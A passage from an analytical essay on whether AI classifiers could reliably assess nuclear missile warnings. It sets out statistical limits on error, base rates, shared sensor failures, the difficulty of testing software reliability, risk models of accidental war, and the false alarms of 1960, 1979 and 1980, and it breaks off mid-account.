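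A state planning a first strike has more reason to hide its missiles than to reveal them, so it would probably interfere to make the attack go undetected. A third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight might want to cause a false alarm, and an intrusion with some other purpose could cause one by accident. In either case, the interference makes attack and non-attack look more alike, which a classifier cannot overcome.

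### The error that no classifier can remove

Suppose a sensor gives one of two readings, bright or dim. Launches produce a bright reading 90% of the time, and reflections do so 20% of the time. Suppose also that launches and reflections are equally common. A classifier must name the cause from the reading. With only two readings, it has four fixed rules to choose from.

| Rule | Launches missed | Reflections reported as launches | Average error |
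|---|---|---|---|
| Report a launch if the reading is bright | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Always report a launch | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Never report a launch | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Report a launch if the reading is dim | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The best rule is wrong in 15% of cases. Choosing at random between rules would not help, because the resulting error rate would lie between theirs.

Statisticians express this limit through the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To calculate it, take the difference between the two probabilities for each reading, ignore the minus signs, add the differences up and halve the total. Here the difference is 70 percentage points for a bright reading and 70 for a dim one, so the distance is 0.7. It would be 0 if launches and reflections produced the same readings equally often, and 1 if they never produced the same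 reading. When both causes are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible average error is

½ (1 − total variation distance) = ½ (1 − 0.7) = 0.15.

The formula works because the best classifier always picks the cause that makes the reading more probable. It is wrong whenever the other cause was the real one, and how often that happens depends on how much the two distributions overlap. Classification can be free of errors only if they do not overlap at all.

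Real attacks are far rarer than reflections, and this prior probability strongly affects how much an operator should believe an alarm. But one form of the limit holds whatever the prior probability is: the share of launches missed and the share of reflections reported as launches always add up to at least 1 minus the distance, which is 30% here. An operator who also reported half of the dim readings as launches would miss only 5% of launches, but false reports would rise from 20% of reflections to 60%.

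More computing cannot reduce the error rate below the minimum set by the data. If a launch and a reflection produce the same reading, a program that receives only that reading cannot tell them apart, however large the program is. This follows from the data-processing inequality in information theory, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its cause.

This supports Bläsius and Siekmann's claim that uncertain data rule out certain conclusions, but it doesn't show how large the error must be. The figure of 15% comes from invented numbers, and a minimum of one in a billion would fit their argument just as well. *Wahrscheinlichkeiten dauerhaft größer Null* (Marischka, 2026) quotes Bläsius's answer, from a 2026 book on AI and war, that any event whose probability stays permanently above zero must eventually happen. That is true if the probability stays above some fixed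 level and each year brings a fresh chance, but an event with a one-in-a-million chance each year takes a million years on average. Bläsius's warning matters in practice only if the error rate of real systems is much higher than that, which the argument from uncertain data cannot establish by itself.

### What better software and more sensors can add

Advocates of AI can accept all this and reply that present systems are far from the minimum. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) credits AI models with recognizing patterns faster than people and analysing data more comprehensively, though it also warns of false alarms. A bright-or-dim reading leaves out the spot's shape, exact brightness and movement, and launches and reflections may be much easier to tell apart when a program uses all of these together. Northrop's trial fits this reply. Its filter removed most of the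 false tracks using data from existing satellites, so the older processing must have left useful information unused.

The design of a satellite's data link can matter as much as the algorithm that analyzes the data, because programs on the ground can't use information that never reaches them. Forden and colleagues contrasted American satellites, which filtered images on board and discarded most of the background, with Russian ones, which apparently sent nearly everything to the ground. The Russian method produced a detailed record of how the Earth's background varies with place and time. The three authors thought that advanced processing of such a record could lead to more sensitive satellites with fewer false alarms.

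Adding sensors can lower the minimum error. In the example, a second sensor with the same error rates would reduce it from 15% to 11.5%, and a third to 6.6%. This holds only if the sensors err independently. If one sunlit cloud dazzles all three, the second and third readings add no information and the minimum stays at 15%. Forden therefore wanted satellites that view the same missile fields from very different directions, since a cloud that reflects sunlight towards one will probably not reflect it towards the other. Tamburrini quotes a similar hope from the US National Security Commission on AI, which recommended using AI to combine data from several sensors and so check what a single one had detected.

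Bläsius and Siekmann expect uncertainty to grow despite the extra sensors, because there will be more drones, satellites and space weapons to tell apart, and more debris burning up in the atmosphere. Both sides can be right, because a more crowded sky can raise the minimum error by adding harmless objects that look like missiles, even though extra readings cannot raise it, since a classifier can always ignore them. Nobody outside the military can say which effect is stronger, because that requires data on how often each kind of object produces each kind of reading.

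An essay in War on the Rocks is sceptical for a different reason. It argues that the American warning system is already advanced, so future AI might bring only incremental gains in the speed and quality of processing. Northrop's result suggests a larger gain in filtering tracks, but the essay's argument is stronger for the later steps, where the information needed is often not in the data.

Leaders can also get more information by waiting. Under the Soviet procedure that Podvig describes, leaders who received an alarm could issue a preliminary command, which enabled the communication links for a launch order but did not order a launch. The general staff then waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. An explosion also reveals what at least one missile carried, which no program could determine from the first few minutes of satellite data. The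 Soviet Union could consider waiting that long because its planners expected enough of their forces to survive.

### Learning from attacks that have not happened

A machine learning system learns to recognize a launch from examples, which are plentiful for some tasks. Test launches, space launches and regional wars all provide examples of plumes. The United States used its Defense Support Program satellites to warn of Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and later conflicts have supplied many more launches. A program that classifies tracks can learn from these, as Northrop's did.

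No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so there are no real examples of such an attack from which a system could learn. Tamburrini notes that a shortage of launch data can reduce a trained system's accuracy, then supposes for the sake of argument that engineers overcome the shortage with synthetic data. Even then, he says, an accurate system could make mistakes, because such systems work statistically.

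A system trained on synthetic data also learns the assumptions of the people who created the data. To simulate an attack, they must decide how many missiles the enemy would fire, from where, in what order and with what decoys. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 had heard repeatedly that an American strike would be massive. A program trained on simulations that reflect the same belief would learn to discount small attacks. That would have helped in 1983, but it would also give an enemy a way to avoid detection.

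Using a frontier model, as Vaddi suggested, would not fill this gap. It learns from far more material about nuclear war than a specialized classifier does, but that material consists of plans, exercises, histories of near misses and fiction. Such material may help a model describe what an attack could look like, but it cannot be used to measure how often the description would be right.

McDonnell and colleagues similarly argue that wars and crises in general are rare and differ from one another, so most of the available data come from peacetime competition. The same action can mean something different in war than in peacetime. Their example is a massive cyberattack, which a program might learn to treat as grounds for a nuclear response. But in a war that has already killed thousands, an enemy who uses a cyberattack instead of missiles may be trying to reduce the violence. A program trained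 only on peacetime data could recommend escalation while the enemy was trying to de-escalate.

### Unfamiliar signals and misplaced confidence

The cyberattack and the equinox alignment of 1983 are both examples of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. PBS notes that the alignment may have been the first since the Soviet satellite system became operational the year before, although it is hard to know whether it surprised the designers. A program trained on that first year of data might have had no comparable case to learn from.

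In the example of the bright reading, suppose that an unusual alignment of sun and clouds raises the share of reflections that look bright from 20% to 80%, while launches look the same as before. A program that follows the old rule would then classify four out of five reflections as launches, and its average error would rise from 15% to 45%. A single bright reading would not show that conditions had changed, and tests on ordinary days would not have revealed the weakness.

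The program's stated confidence also goes wrong. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 82 of every 100 events it labels "82% likely to be a launch" are launches. In ordinary conditions, with launches and reflections equally common, 82% is the correct figure after a bright reading. Under the unusual alignment the correct figure is 53%, but the program would still report 82%. A commander who had learned from long experience to trust the program's figures would be misled. A system that is well calibrated on one mix of cases may therefore be poorly calibrated on another.

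More data on sunlight can reduce this risk. Satellites watch the Earth for years, so engineers can collect reflections from every season and angle, and a long record like Russia's would help. But Forden also concluded that a system watching continuously for years was bound to encounter unexpected phenomena. A nuclear war would add many that no archive contains, such as damaged satellites, large-scale jamming and the effects of the first explosions on the sensors.

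Learned systems can also fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person. Tamburrini describes image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches and three-dimensional models of turtles for rifles after researchers made small, carefully designed changes that people would hardly notice. The researchers were trying to fool the systems, so the experiments do not show how often such errors would occur by chance, but they do show that a system can make errors unlike those a person would make. Stadelmann (2026), writing about AI in emergency response in *Lernen in komplexen Systemen*, argues that modern systems still make some errors that look senseless to people, even though they match or exceed human performance on average. Good average performance is therefore weak evidence that a system has assessed a particular unusual alarm correctly.

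One remedy is to make a system recognize when a signal is unlike anything in its training data. A basic classifier does not do this. If its only categories are missiles, space launches and reflections, it divides 100% of its confidence among those three, even when the cause is something else. Adding an "unknown" category helps only if the engineers can specify what belongs in it. They can instead measure how far each new signal lies from the training examples and flag those beyond a certain distance. That distance is another threshold, and setting it means risking either too many warnings or too few.

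In nuclear warning, such a flag has two weaknesses. The most dangerous false signals closely resemble a missile's plume, as the sunlit clouds of 1983 apparently did, and a program might not flag them as unfamiliar. A real nuclear attack would be unlike anything that has ever happened, so a well-designed program ought to flag it. The duty officers would then learn, when they had the least time to make their own assessment, that the program's was unreliable.

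## How reliable would the machine have to be, and could that be shown?

The example of the bright reading assumed that launches and reflections are equally common. In practice almost every odd signal that reaches a warning centre is harmless, and none has ever come from a nuclear attack. A machine would therefore have to be far more reliable than that example suggests before anyone should believe its alarm.

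### What one alarm is worth

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The theorem then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence are the prior probability of an attack, written as odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there is none.

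Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a million ambiguous events is a real attack, and that a machine raises the alarm in 99% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless events. Its likelihood ratio is 99% divided by 0.1%, or 990. An alarm multiplies the odds of a real attack by this ratio, from about 1:1,000,000 to 990:1,000,000, so the alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being true.

Counting cases gives the same answer. A billion ambiguous events would include 1,000 attacks. The machine would catch 990 of them, but it would also mistake about a million harmless events for attacks. An officer who received an alarm would have roughly one chance in a thousand of facing a real attack, even though the machine classifies 99.9% of all events correctly.

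Catching the last 1% of attacks would raise the likelihood ratio only from 990 to 1,000, so reducing false alarms matters far more. For an alarm to be 99% likely to indicate a real attack under the same prior, the ratio would have to be about 99 million. If the machine still caught 99% of attacks, it could raise only one false alarm in 100 million harmless events.

### Sensors that fail together

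Nobody expects a single sensor to perform that well, so the United States looks for confirmation from a second kind of sensor. If the second sensor is as good as the first and their errors are independent, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again, raising the chance of a real attack from 0.1% to about 50%.

Now suppose the second sensor also raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases in which the first does. This could happen if one cloud dazzles both sensors or one faulty computer garbles both sets of data, which engineers call a common-cause error. The second alarm is now only about ten times as likely in an attack as after a false alarm from the first sensor, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 9.9 instead of 990. The chance of a real attack is about 1%. Testing the second sensor on its own would not reveal the problem, because its overall false-alarm rate could still be 0.1%.

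If one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also triggers every other sensor, the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 10,000. With the prior of one in a million, the chance of a real attack would stay below 1%, however many sensors reported one.

A warning centre might try to avoid this by having separate teams write separate programs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes a test of that idea. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson obtained 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

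Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give one explanation for why separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably difficult and another version is more likely to fail on it too. They add that separate versions do improve reliability, though much less than they would if their failures were independent. Two AI systems from different companies could have even more in common than Knight and Leveson's programs if both had learned from the same archive of launches and reflections.

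### A prior that nobody can measure

If a crisis raises the prior probability of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same machine has about a 50% chance of being true. The table gives the probability of a real attack in each version of the example.

| Evidence | Calm (prior of one in a million) | Crisis (prior of one in a thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
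| Two alarms, independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, second sensor shares 10% of the first one's errors | 1% | 91% |

The sensors are equally good in both columns. The crisis raises the odds about as much as an extra independent alarm would, similar to the weight NORAD reportedly gave to strategic intelligence.

Nobody can check the prior by counting past attacks, since there have been none. The physicist Max Tegmark writes in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) that nobody knows the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war and that estimates vary widely. The probability of a deliberate surprise attack is no easier to measure. If two analysts' prior odds differ by a factor of 100, their odds will still differ by the same factor after they see the same alarm.

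The prior also depends on what counts as an ambiguous event. The Space Force's 6,500 potential missile events a month come to 78,000 a year, and if one in a million of those were a nuclear attack, there would be an attack about every 13 years, which is far too often. Around 1980, officers found only a hundred or so events a year alarming enough to confer about. If only events like those count, the same prior means one attack in 10,000 years. A prior that is reasonable at one stage of the process can therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred at another.

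Any machine that outputs a probability of attack must use a prior. If engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, its prior is 50%. With a likelihood ratio of 990, it would give a 99.9% probability that an alarm was a real attack, when the correct figure in the calm example is 0.1%. Engineers can adjust the output for a different prior, but somebody has to choose that prior.

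The program could instead give only the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the commander. That would at least separate what the sensors measured from what analysts believe about the enemy. But the commander would still have to supply a prior that nobody can measure. The likelihood ratio would be uncertain too, because one of its two terms is the probability of the signal during an attack, which engineers can only simulate.

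### Where to set the threshold

Even people who agree on the probability of an attack may disagree about whether to treat the report as true. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let F be the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of dismissing a real attack. Acting on the report has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and dismissing it has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the better choice when

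p / (1 − p) > F / M

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a probability of 50%. Someone who considers a false alarm 99 times worse than a missed attack should require 99%, and someone who considers a missed attack nine times worse than a false alarm should act at 10%. After the single alarm in a crisis, with its probability of about 50%, the second person would act and the first would not. Neither would have misread the data, and a better calibrated machine would not make them agree, because they weigh the errors differently.

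Their disagreement may be about strategy as well as values. An official who trusts the submarines at sea to survive loses relatively little by waiting, so for him M is low. Another may fear that a first strike would destroy the ability to retaliate, or that an enemy would exploit any hesitation. Marsh wrote that the military does not want to fail to strike back when the country is under attack. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because their designers weigh safety from faults against safety from the enemy. Forces that could better survive an attack would lower M and so justify a higher threshold, even if the sensors stayed the same.

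F also depends on what action would follow the alarm. Ordering bomber crews to start their engines over a false alarm wastes fuel and may worry the other side, while launching missiles could kill millions of people. These actions should have very different thresholds, so a machine that reports only "attack" or "no attack" cannot serve both. The three levels of conference handled this by requiring more evidence for each step.

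Barrett and colleagues assume in their risk model that the United States and Russia would need both satellite and radar evidence before launching in calm times, but only one of the two in a crisis. In the example, these rules set the same threshold, because two independent alarms in calm times and one alarm in a crisis each give about a 50% probability of a real attack. That threshold is right only if launching by mistake is no worse than missing an attack. But if the sensors share a tenth of their errors, two alarms in calm times are 99% likely to be false.

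### How many chances to be wrong?

The number of mistaken verdicts in a year depends on how many ambiguous events the machine has to judge. The public figures on such events are more than forty years old. Phillips, in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?*, counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences in the United States from January 1979 to June 1980. Many took place only because a change to a satellite or radar might upset the computers. Officers called another 148 conferences, about 100 a year, because their displays seemed to indicate a possible attack. Five more events led to threat assessment conferences.

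The counts that Barrett and colleagues use for 1977 to 1983 evidently leave out the routine conferences. Those counts total 999 display conferences, or about 143 a year, and six threat assessment conferences. Phillips lists three threat assessment conferences in 1980, while Barrett and colleagues give no more than two for any year. The difference may come from the event of 6 June 1980, when NORAD reproduced a computer fault to trace it.

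With 100 ambiguous events a year, a machine that mistook 0.1% of them for attacks would raise a false alarm once every ten years on average. To limit false alarms to one every 1,000 years, it could mistake only one event in 100,000 for an attack.

One false verdict in 1,000 years, or roughly one in nine million hours of operation, is not an extreme demand. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners that is about a hundred times stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Over thirty years, a warning system that only just met the 1,000-year standard would have a 3% chance of reporting an attack that wasn't happening.

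### The rule of three

If false attack verdicts occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year, the probability of T years without one is e^(−λT). Butler and Finelli use the same formula for software failures in general. If the true rate were one in 1,000 years, the probability of T years without a false verdict would be e^(−T/1,000).

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, a tester needs a record so long that a machine with a rate of one in 1,000 years would have only a 5% chance of producing it:

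e^(−T/1,000) = 0.05, so T = 1,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3,000 years

To show with 95 percent confidence that a machine averages fewer than one false verdict in a given interval, testers need a failure-free record about three times as long as that interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the multiple is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. Thirty years without a false verdict would show only that the machine averages fewer than one every ten years.

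In principle the 3,000 years could be the combined experience of many copies of the warning program, but all the copies would receive data about the same sky, so one strange cloud could mislead every one of them. Aircraft makers can combine the experience of a thousand aircraft because the aircraft make different flights in different weather.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result. If a system runs through a test without failing, a person with no prior knowledge should give it only a 50:50 chance of running for as long again without failing. In another of their examples, a tester needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand. Even if the system never fails in the test, the tester can conclude that it meets the requirement only by having essentially believed so before the test began.

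Finding and correcting faults doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times the new estimate, so each gain in reliability took proportionally more testing. This is because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

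A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program has to run for a new period without failures before anyone can be confident in it. The same problem arises each time engineers retrain a machine learning system on new data. Retraining can change how the system responds to events unrelated to that data, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

Evidence other than test results can help, but probably not enough. If a company has used the same methods on ten projects and all ten met the standard, the chance that the eleventh will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%, by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. Mathematical proof can show only that a program matches its specification, and nobody has a precise specification of what every attack would look like. Littlewood and Strigini also recommend simple designs that change in small steps, which is hard to do with a large neural network.

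These limits are familiar in ordinary safety engineering. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Testing without waiting 3,000 years

Butler and Finelli give defenders of machine assessment part of a good reply. A system is easier to test if it receives few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli's main concern was software such as flight control, which may receive ten inputs a second. They calculated that if such a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, testers could expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3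 years for a system that receives one input a day, and to 16 days if it receives one a month.

Butler and Finelli thought this was of little use to them, because real-time systems rarely work so slowly. Attack assessment is unusual because, although the sensors produce data constantly, events that seem to call for a verdict may come only a hundred times a year. At that rate, three thousand years of operation would produce 300,000 ambiguous events, which a computer could replay in a little over eight hours at a tenth of a second each. If a realistic replay took a thousand times longer, it would still take only about a year.

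Finding 300,000 suitable events would be difficult. At 100 a year, a forty-year archive would contain only 4,000, and a perfect score on those would show that the machine makes fewer than one false verdict in about 13 years. Raw tracks are more plentiful. The Space Force now records 300,000 potential missile events in about four years, but most are easy to reject. Correct verdicts on a million easy cases would be little evidence that the machine can judge the few that look like missiles. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use.

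Engineers could enlarge the archive by altering records of real events, for example by changing the angle of the sun or adding a radar fault. They could also simulate new events. Tests on these cases can reveal weaknesses, but the failure rate they yield is only as realistic as the mix of cases the engineers chose.

Another option is to run the machine beside the existing system for several years without letting anyone act on its output. The trial would test it on real surprises, in the order and with the data gaps that officers face. Each year of the trial adds only one year of evidence, but it can reveal a bad machine quickly. A machine that barely met the 1,000-year standard would have only a 1% chance of producing a false attack verdict in ten years, so a single false verdict in that time would be strong evidence that the machine did not meet the standard.

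Archives and trial runs consist mainly of peacetime data, so the false-alarm rate in a crisis might differ from the rate testers measured.

Shared errors are even harder to measure. In the illustrative example, two sensors with independent errors would both raise a false alarm in one of every million ambiguous events. If the second sensor shared a tenth of the first one's errors, both would raise a false alarm once in 10,000 events, or about once a century. After forty years without a joint false alarm, the country still could not tell whether the sensors' errors were independent. Butler and Finelli describe a similar case, in which two programs fail together a thousand times more often than they would if their errors were independent. A century of testing would probably still produce no joint failure.

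### Testing for a missed attack

Testing whether a machine would detect an attack requires a different measure, its probability of failure on demand, because the machine has to work on the rare occasion when it is needed. Engineers use the same measure for the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. To show with 95% confidence that a machine detects at least 99% of attacks, it would have to detect about 300 representative attacks in a row, but there have been no real attacks to test it on.

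Test launches, regional wars and simulations can only partly substitute for data on real nuclear attacks, because an enemy who knew how the machine worked would look for an attack that its designers had not simulated. Running the machine alongside the existing system would reveal almost nothing about how well it would detect an attack, because as long as no attack came, a machine that would miss every attack would have the same detection record as one that would miss none.

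A program that always reported "no attack" would pass the 3,000-year test for false alarms. Testers therefore have to measure false alarms and missed attacks at the same threshold. Because they can measure only false alarms well, a company that has to prove its product works will be tempted to design it to avoid them, even though it may then miss more attacks. People who worry most about accidental war might welcome that bias, but a commander responsible for deterrence would not.

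Bläsius and Siekmann contrast warning systems with self-driving cars. New technologies usually become safer through trial and error, they write, and many experts expect autonomous driving to reduce accidents. After a Tesla mistook a truck's tarpaulin for open road and crashed, engineers corrected the error and made the classification more robust. Such a crash causes limited losses, unlike a nuclear war, and developers can try out a warning system only in simulation.

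The contrast is right about missed attacks and false alarms that lead to a launch, but too strong for false alarms that people catch. Marsh reported in 1985 that investigations of NORAD's false alarms had led to stricter procedures, and that no false alarms had occurred since 1980. NORAD could learn from those errors because people recognized them in time. A machine that only advises could improve in the same way, but one that acted on its own assessment might have no chance to improve after an error.

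Advocates can also object to the standard itself. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk because human surgeons often fail. By the same reasoning, a warning machine would only have to be better than the present system, even if it were far from perfect. Nobody has shown that the present system meets the 1,000-year standard either. Barrett and colleagues assume that it has worked in much the same way since about 1975, and as of 2012 they knew of no American alarm that had reached the highest level of conference. Thirty-seven years with no known alarm of that kind rule out only a rate above about one every 12 years.

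This objection is fair, but it doesn't make it any easier to prove that the machine is better. If neither the officers nor the machine falsely reported an attack during a trial, the trial could not show which was safer. A useful comparison would have to look at errors common enough to count. For example, testers could measure how many of the hundred or so ambiguous events a year the machine explains correctly, and how much sooner than the crew.

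### Estimating the risk of accidental war

Some researchers have tried to estimate the probability of the final error from the steps that lead to it. This method, probabilistic risk assessment, is common in nuclear power and spaceflight. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman considers it promising for nuclear deterrence but says it needs significant further research.

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used false-alarm data from NORAD to estimate that, under a launch-on-warning policy, a long crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm serious enough to set off a nuclear strike. Barrett and colleagues point out that the paper did not estimate how likely such a crisis was.

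Marsh had already criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey, which counted every conference about a possible threat as a false alarm. NORAD used that term only for displays that wrongly showed missiles heading for defended territory. The model also assumed that a country would launch automatically if officers could not explain an alarm in time. Marsh attributed the growing number of conferences partly to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling them. If the 50% figure rests on the same definitions, it is closer to the chance that officers would run out of time than to the chance of war.

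In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the risk that an alarm stays unexplained depends heavily on how long leaders have to decide. They assume that the time officers need to explain an alarm varies at random around an average of y minutes. If leaders have w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained when time runs out is e^(−w/y). Their middle estimate for y is 3.5 minutes. For an American president launching on data from one kind of sensor, their middle estimates for w are about 20 minutes against intercontinental missiles and 3.25 minutes against missiles from submarines. The chance that an alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is therefore 0.3% in the first case and 40% in the second.

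These figures support the case for using AI to help investigate alarms. If software halved the average time needed to explain an alarm, the 40% would fall to 16%, although the wait for radar would limit the time saved.

Barrett and colleagues estimate the yearly probability that the United States or Russia launches because of a false alarm at 2% on average, with a median of 0.9% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%. They assume that alarms are as frequent now as they were from 1977 to 1983, that the most likely rate of US-Russian crises is one in fifty years, and that each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.

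There is almost no data on the most important human step, the decision whether to launch after a serious false alarm. For calm times, Barrett and colleagues had one case, Russia's alert in 1995, which did not lead to a launch. From that case, their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three. For a crisis they had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

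Forty years without a mistaken launch would do little to narrow the range. By the rule of three, that record would rule out only yearly rates above about 7.5%, just beyond the top of the range.

Reducing false alarms lowers the estimated risk, but less than proportionally, partly because the statistical method treats a shorter list of past false alarms as weaker evidence that officers will stop the next one. Giving leaders more time has a large effect, and two ways of doing so don't require anyone to prove how reliable a piece of software is. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If both lowered their alert level half of the time, it would fall to 0.5%.

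RAND noted in 2016 that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Without one, officials have no agreed baseline for judging whether a new warning program has made such a war less likely.

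## Would a machine have done better in past false alarms?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the risk of a mistaken launch, so both sides of the debate argue from past false alarms. They cite five of these most often.

| Date | What the warning system reported | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A Soviet missile attack, reportedly with 99.9% certainty | A new radar in Greenland had picked up echoes from the Moon |
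| 9 November 1979 | An all-out Soviet attack | Data from a simulated attack had reached live displays |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | From two to more than 2,000 Soviet missiles, depending on the command post and the minute | A faulty chip had garbled routine messages |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | High clouds had probably reflected sunlight towards a satellite |
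| 25 January 1995 | A possible missile rising from the sea near Norway | Scientists had launched a research rocket |

People judged all five alarms false, and nobody fired a weapon. Whether a machine would have done worse depends largely on which data it received. A program given only the data behind the alarm would usually have confirmed it, while one that could compare data from all the sensors might have rejected the alarms of 1979 and 1980 faster than people did.

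### The Moon, 1960

The radar at Thule in Greenland, the first in a chain of missile-warning radars facing the Arctic, went into service on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the Moon, which looked like a possible missile attack. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues described the event in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a secret history that the Institute for Defense Analyses produced for the Pentagon in 1975. They wrote that the system predicted no impact points. Both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false.

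Other accounts give different reasons. Ahuja's *Man and Machine* (2013) quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who wrote that NORAD's deputy commander thought an attack very unlikely while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the United Nations in New York. The deputy commander also knew that the radar was only days old and that engineers were still running it in. Bläsius and Siekmann mention only Khrushchev. In the political scientist Nathan Orlando's version, which the Russian outlet RTVI summarized, the radar site explained the error before NORAD informed the president.

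These accounts could all be true, since officers might have noticed the missing impact points, thought of Khrushchev and heard from the radar site within a few minutes. But the 1975 history, the closest of them to an official record, mentions only the impact points. Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a television re-creation of that night, also describes NORAD's commander deciding after the computers showed neither a point of origin nor an impact point. Khrushchev's visit may have mattered less than the popular version suggests.

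MacKenzie gives 99.9% as the meaning of a level 5 alarm, and the figure also appears in Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had been in service for less than a week, so nobody could have known from experience that such alarms were right 999 times in 1,000.

In this case a machine did assess the data, and it was wrong. A modern classifier trained on simulated missile tracks could repeat the error unless its training data also included radar echoes from the Moon, which is about 80 times as far away as the radar's 3,000-mile design range. A much simpler program would have caught the mistake by rejecting any reported attack with no launch point and no target. Engineers later changed the radar's processing to filter out such echoes. The argument from Khrushchev's visit is harder to automate because a designer would have to quantify how much his presence in New York lowered the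 chance of an attack.

### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

In November 1979 NORAD was testing new warning software with a simulated world war. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test involved hundreds of artificial launch messages. Some of this data reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion; the simulation was running on NORAD's computers as a test and "inexplicably" crossed over to the regular display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error.

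*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes how operators saw the signs of a full-scale attack on command posts, bombers and land-based missiles. The best early account is *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a declassified set of memos for President Carter. In it, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real. But SAC and the Pentagon's command centre received some sensor data directly, and within a minute officers there noticed things that could not be true in a real attack. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected nothing, although NORAD's screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way.

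Brown told Carter that a threat assessment conference had settled the matter in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first false data to NORAD's assessment. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off. The president was not aboard.

The best-known story about this alarm may partly describe a different one. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recounted what Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him with a phone call at three in the morning and reported first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. But a later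 summary by the National Security Archive quotes Odom as saying that he listened to the conference call of 3 June 1980, during an alarm that began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, so someone may have confused the two events. On either night, officers at the command posts had reason to doubt the alarm within minutes, while Brzezinski was still relying on the raw missile count as he prepared to wake the president.

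A program that read only NORAD's processed data would have reported an attack, since engineers had written that data to look like one. A classifier trained on simulated attacks would have been especially confident, because this was another simulated attack. A program that compared the display with data from the satellites and radars could have found the contradiction in seconds. Of the five alarms, this one gives the strongest support for machine assessment, though ordinary software of the time could have made the simple check required.

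### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending filler messages. These had the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a chip in a communications device began turning some of the zeros into twos.

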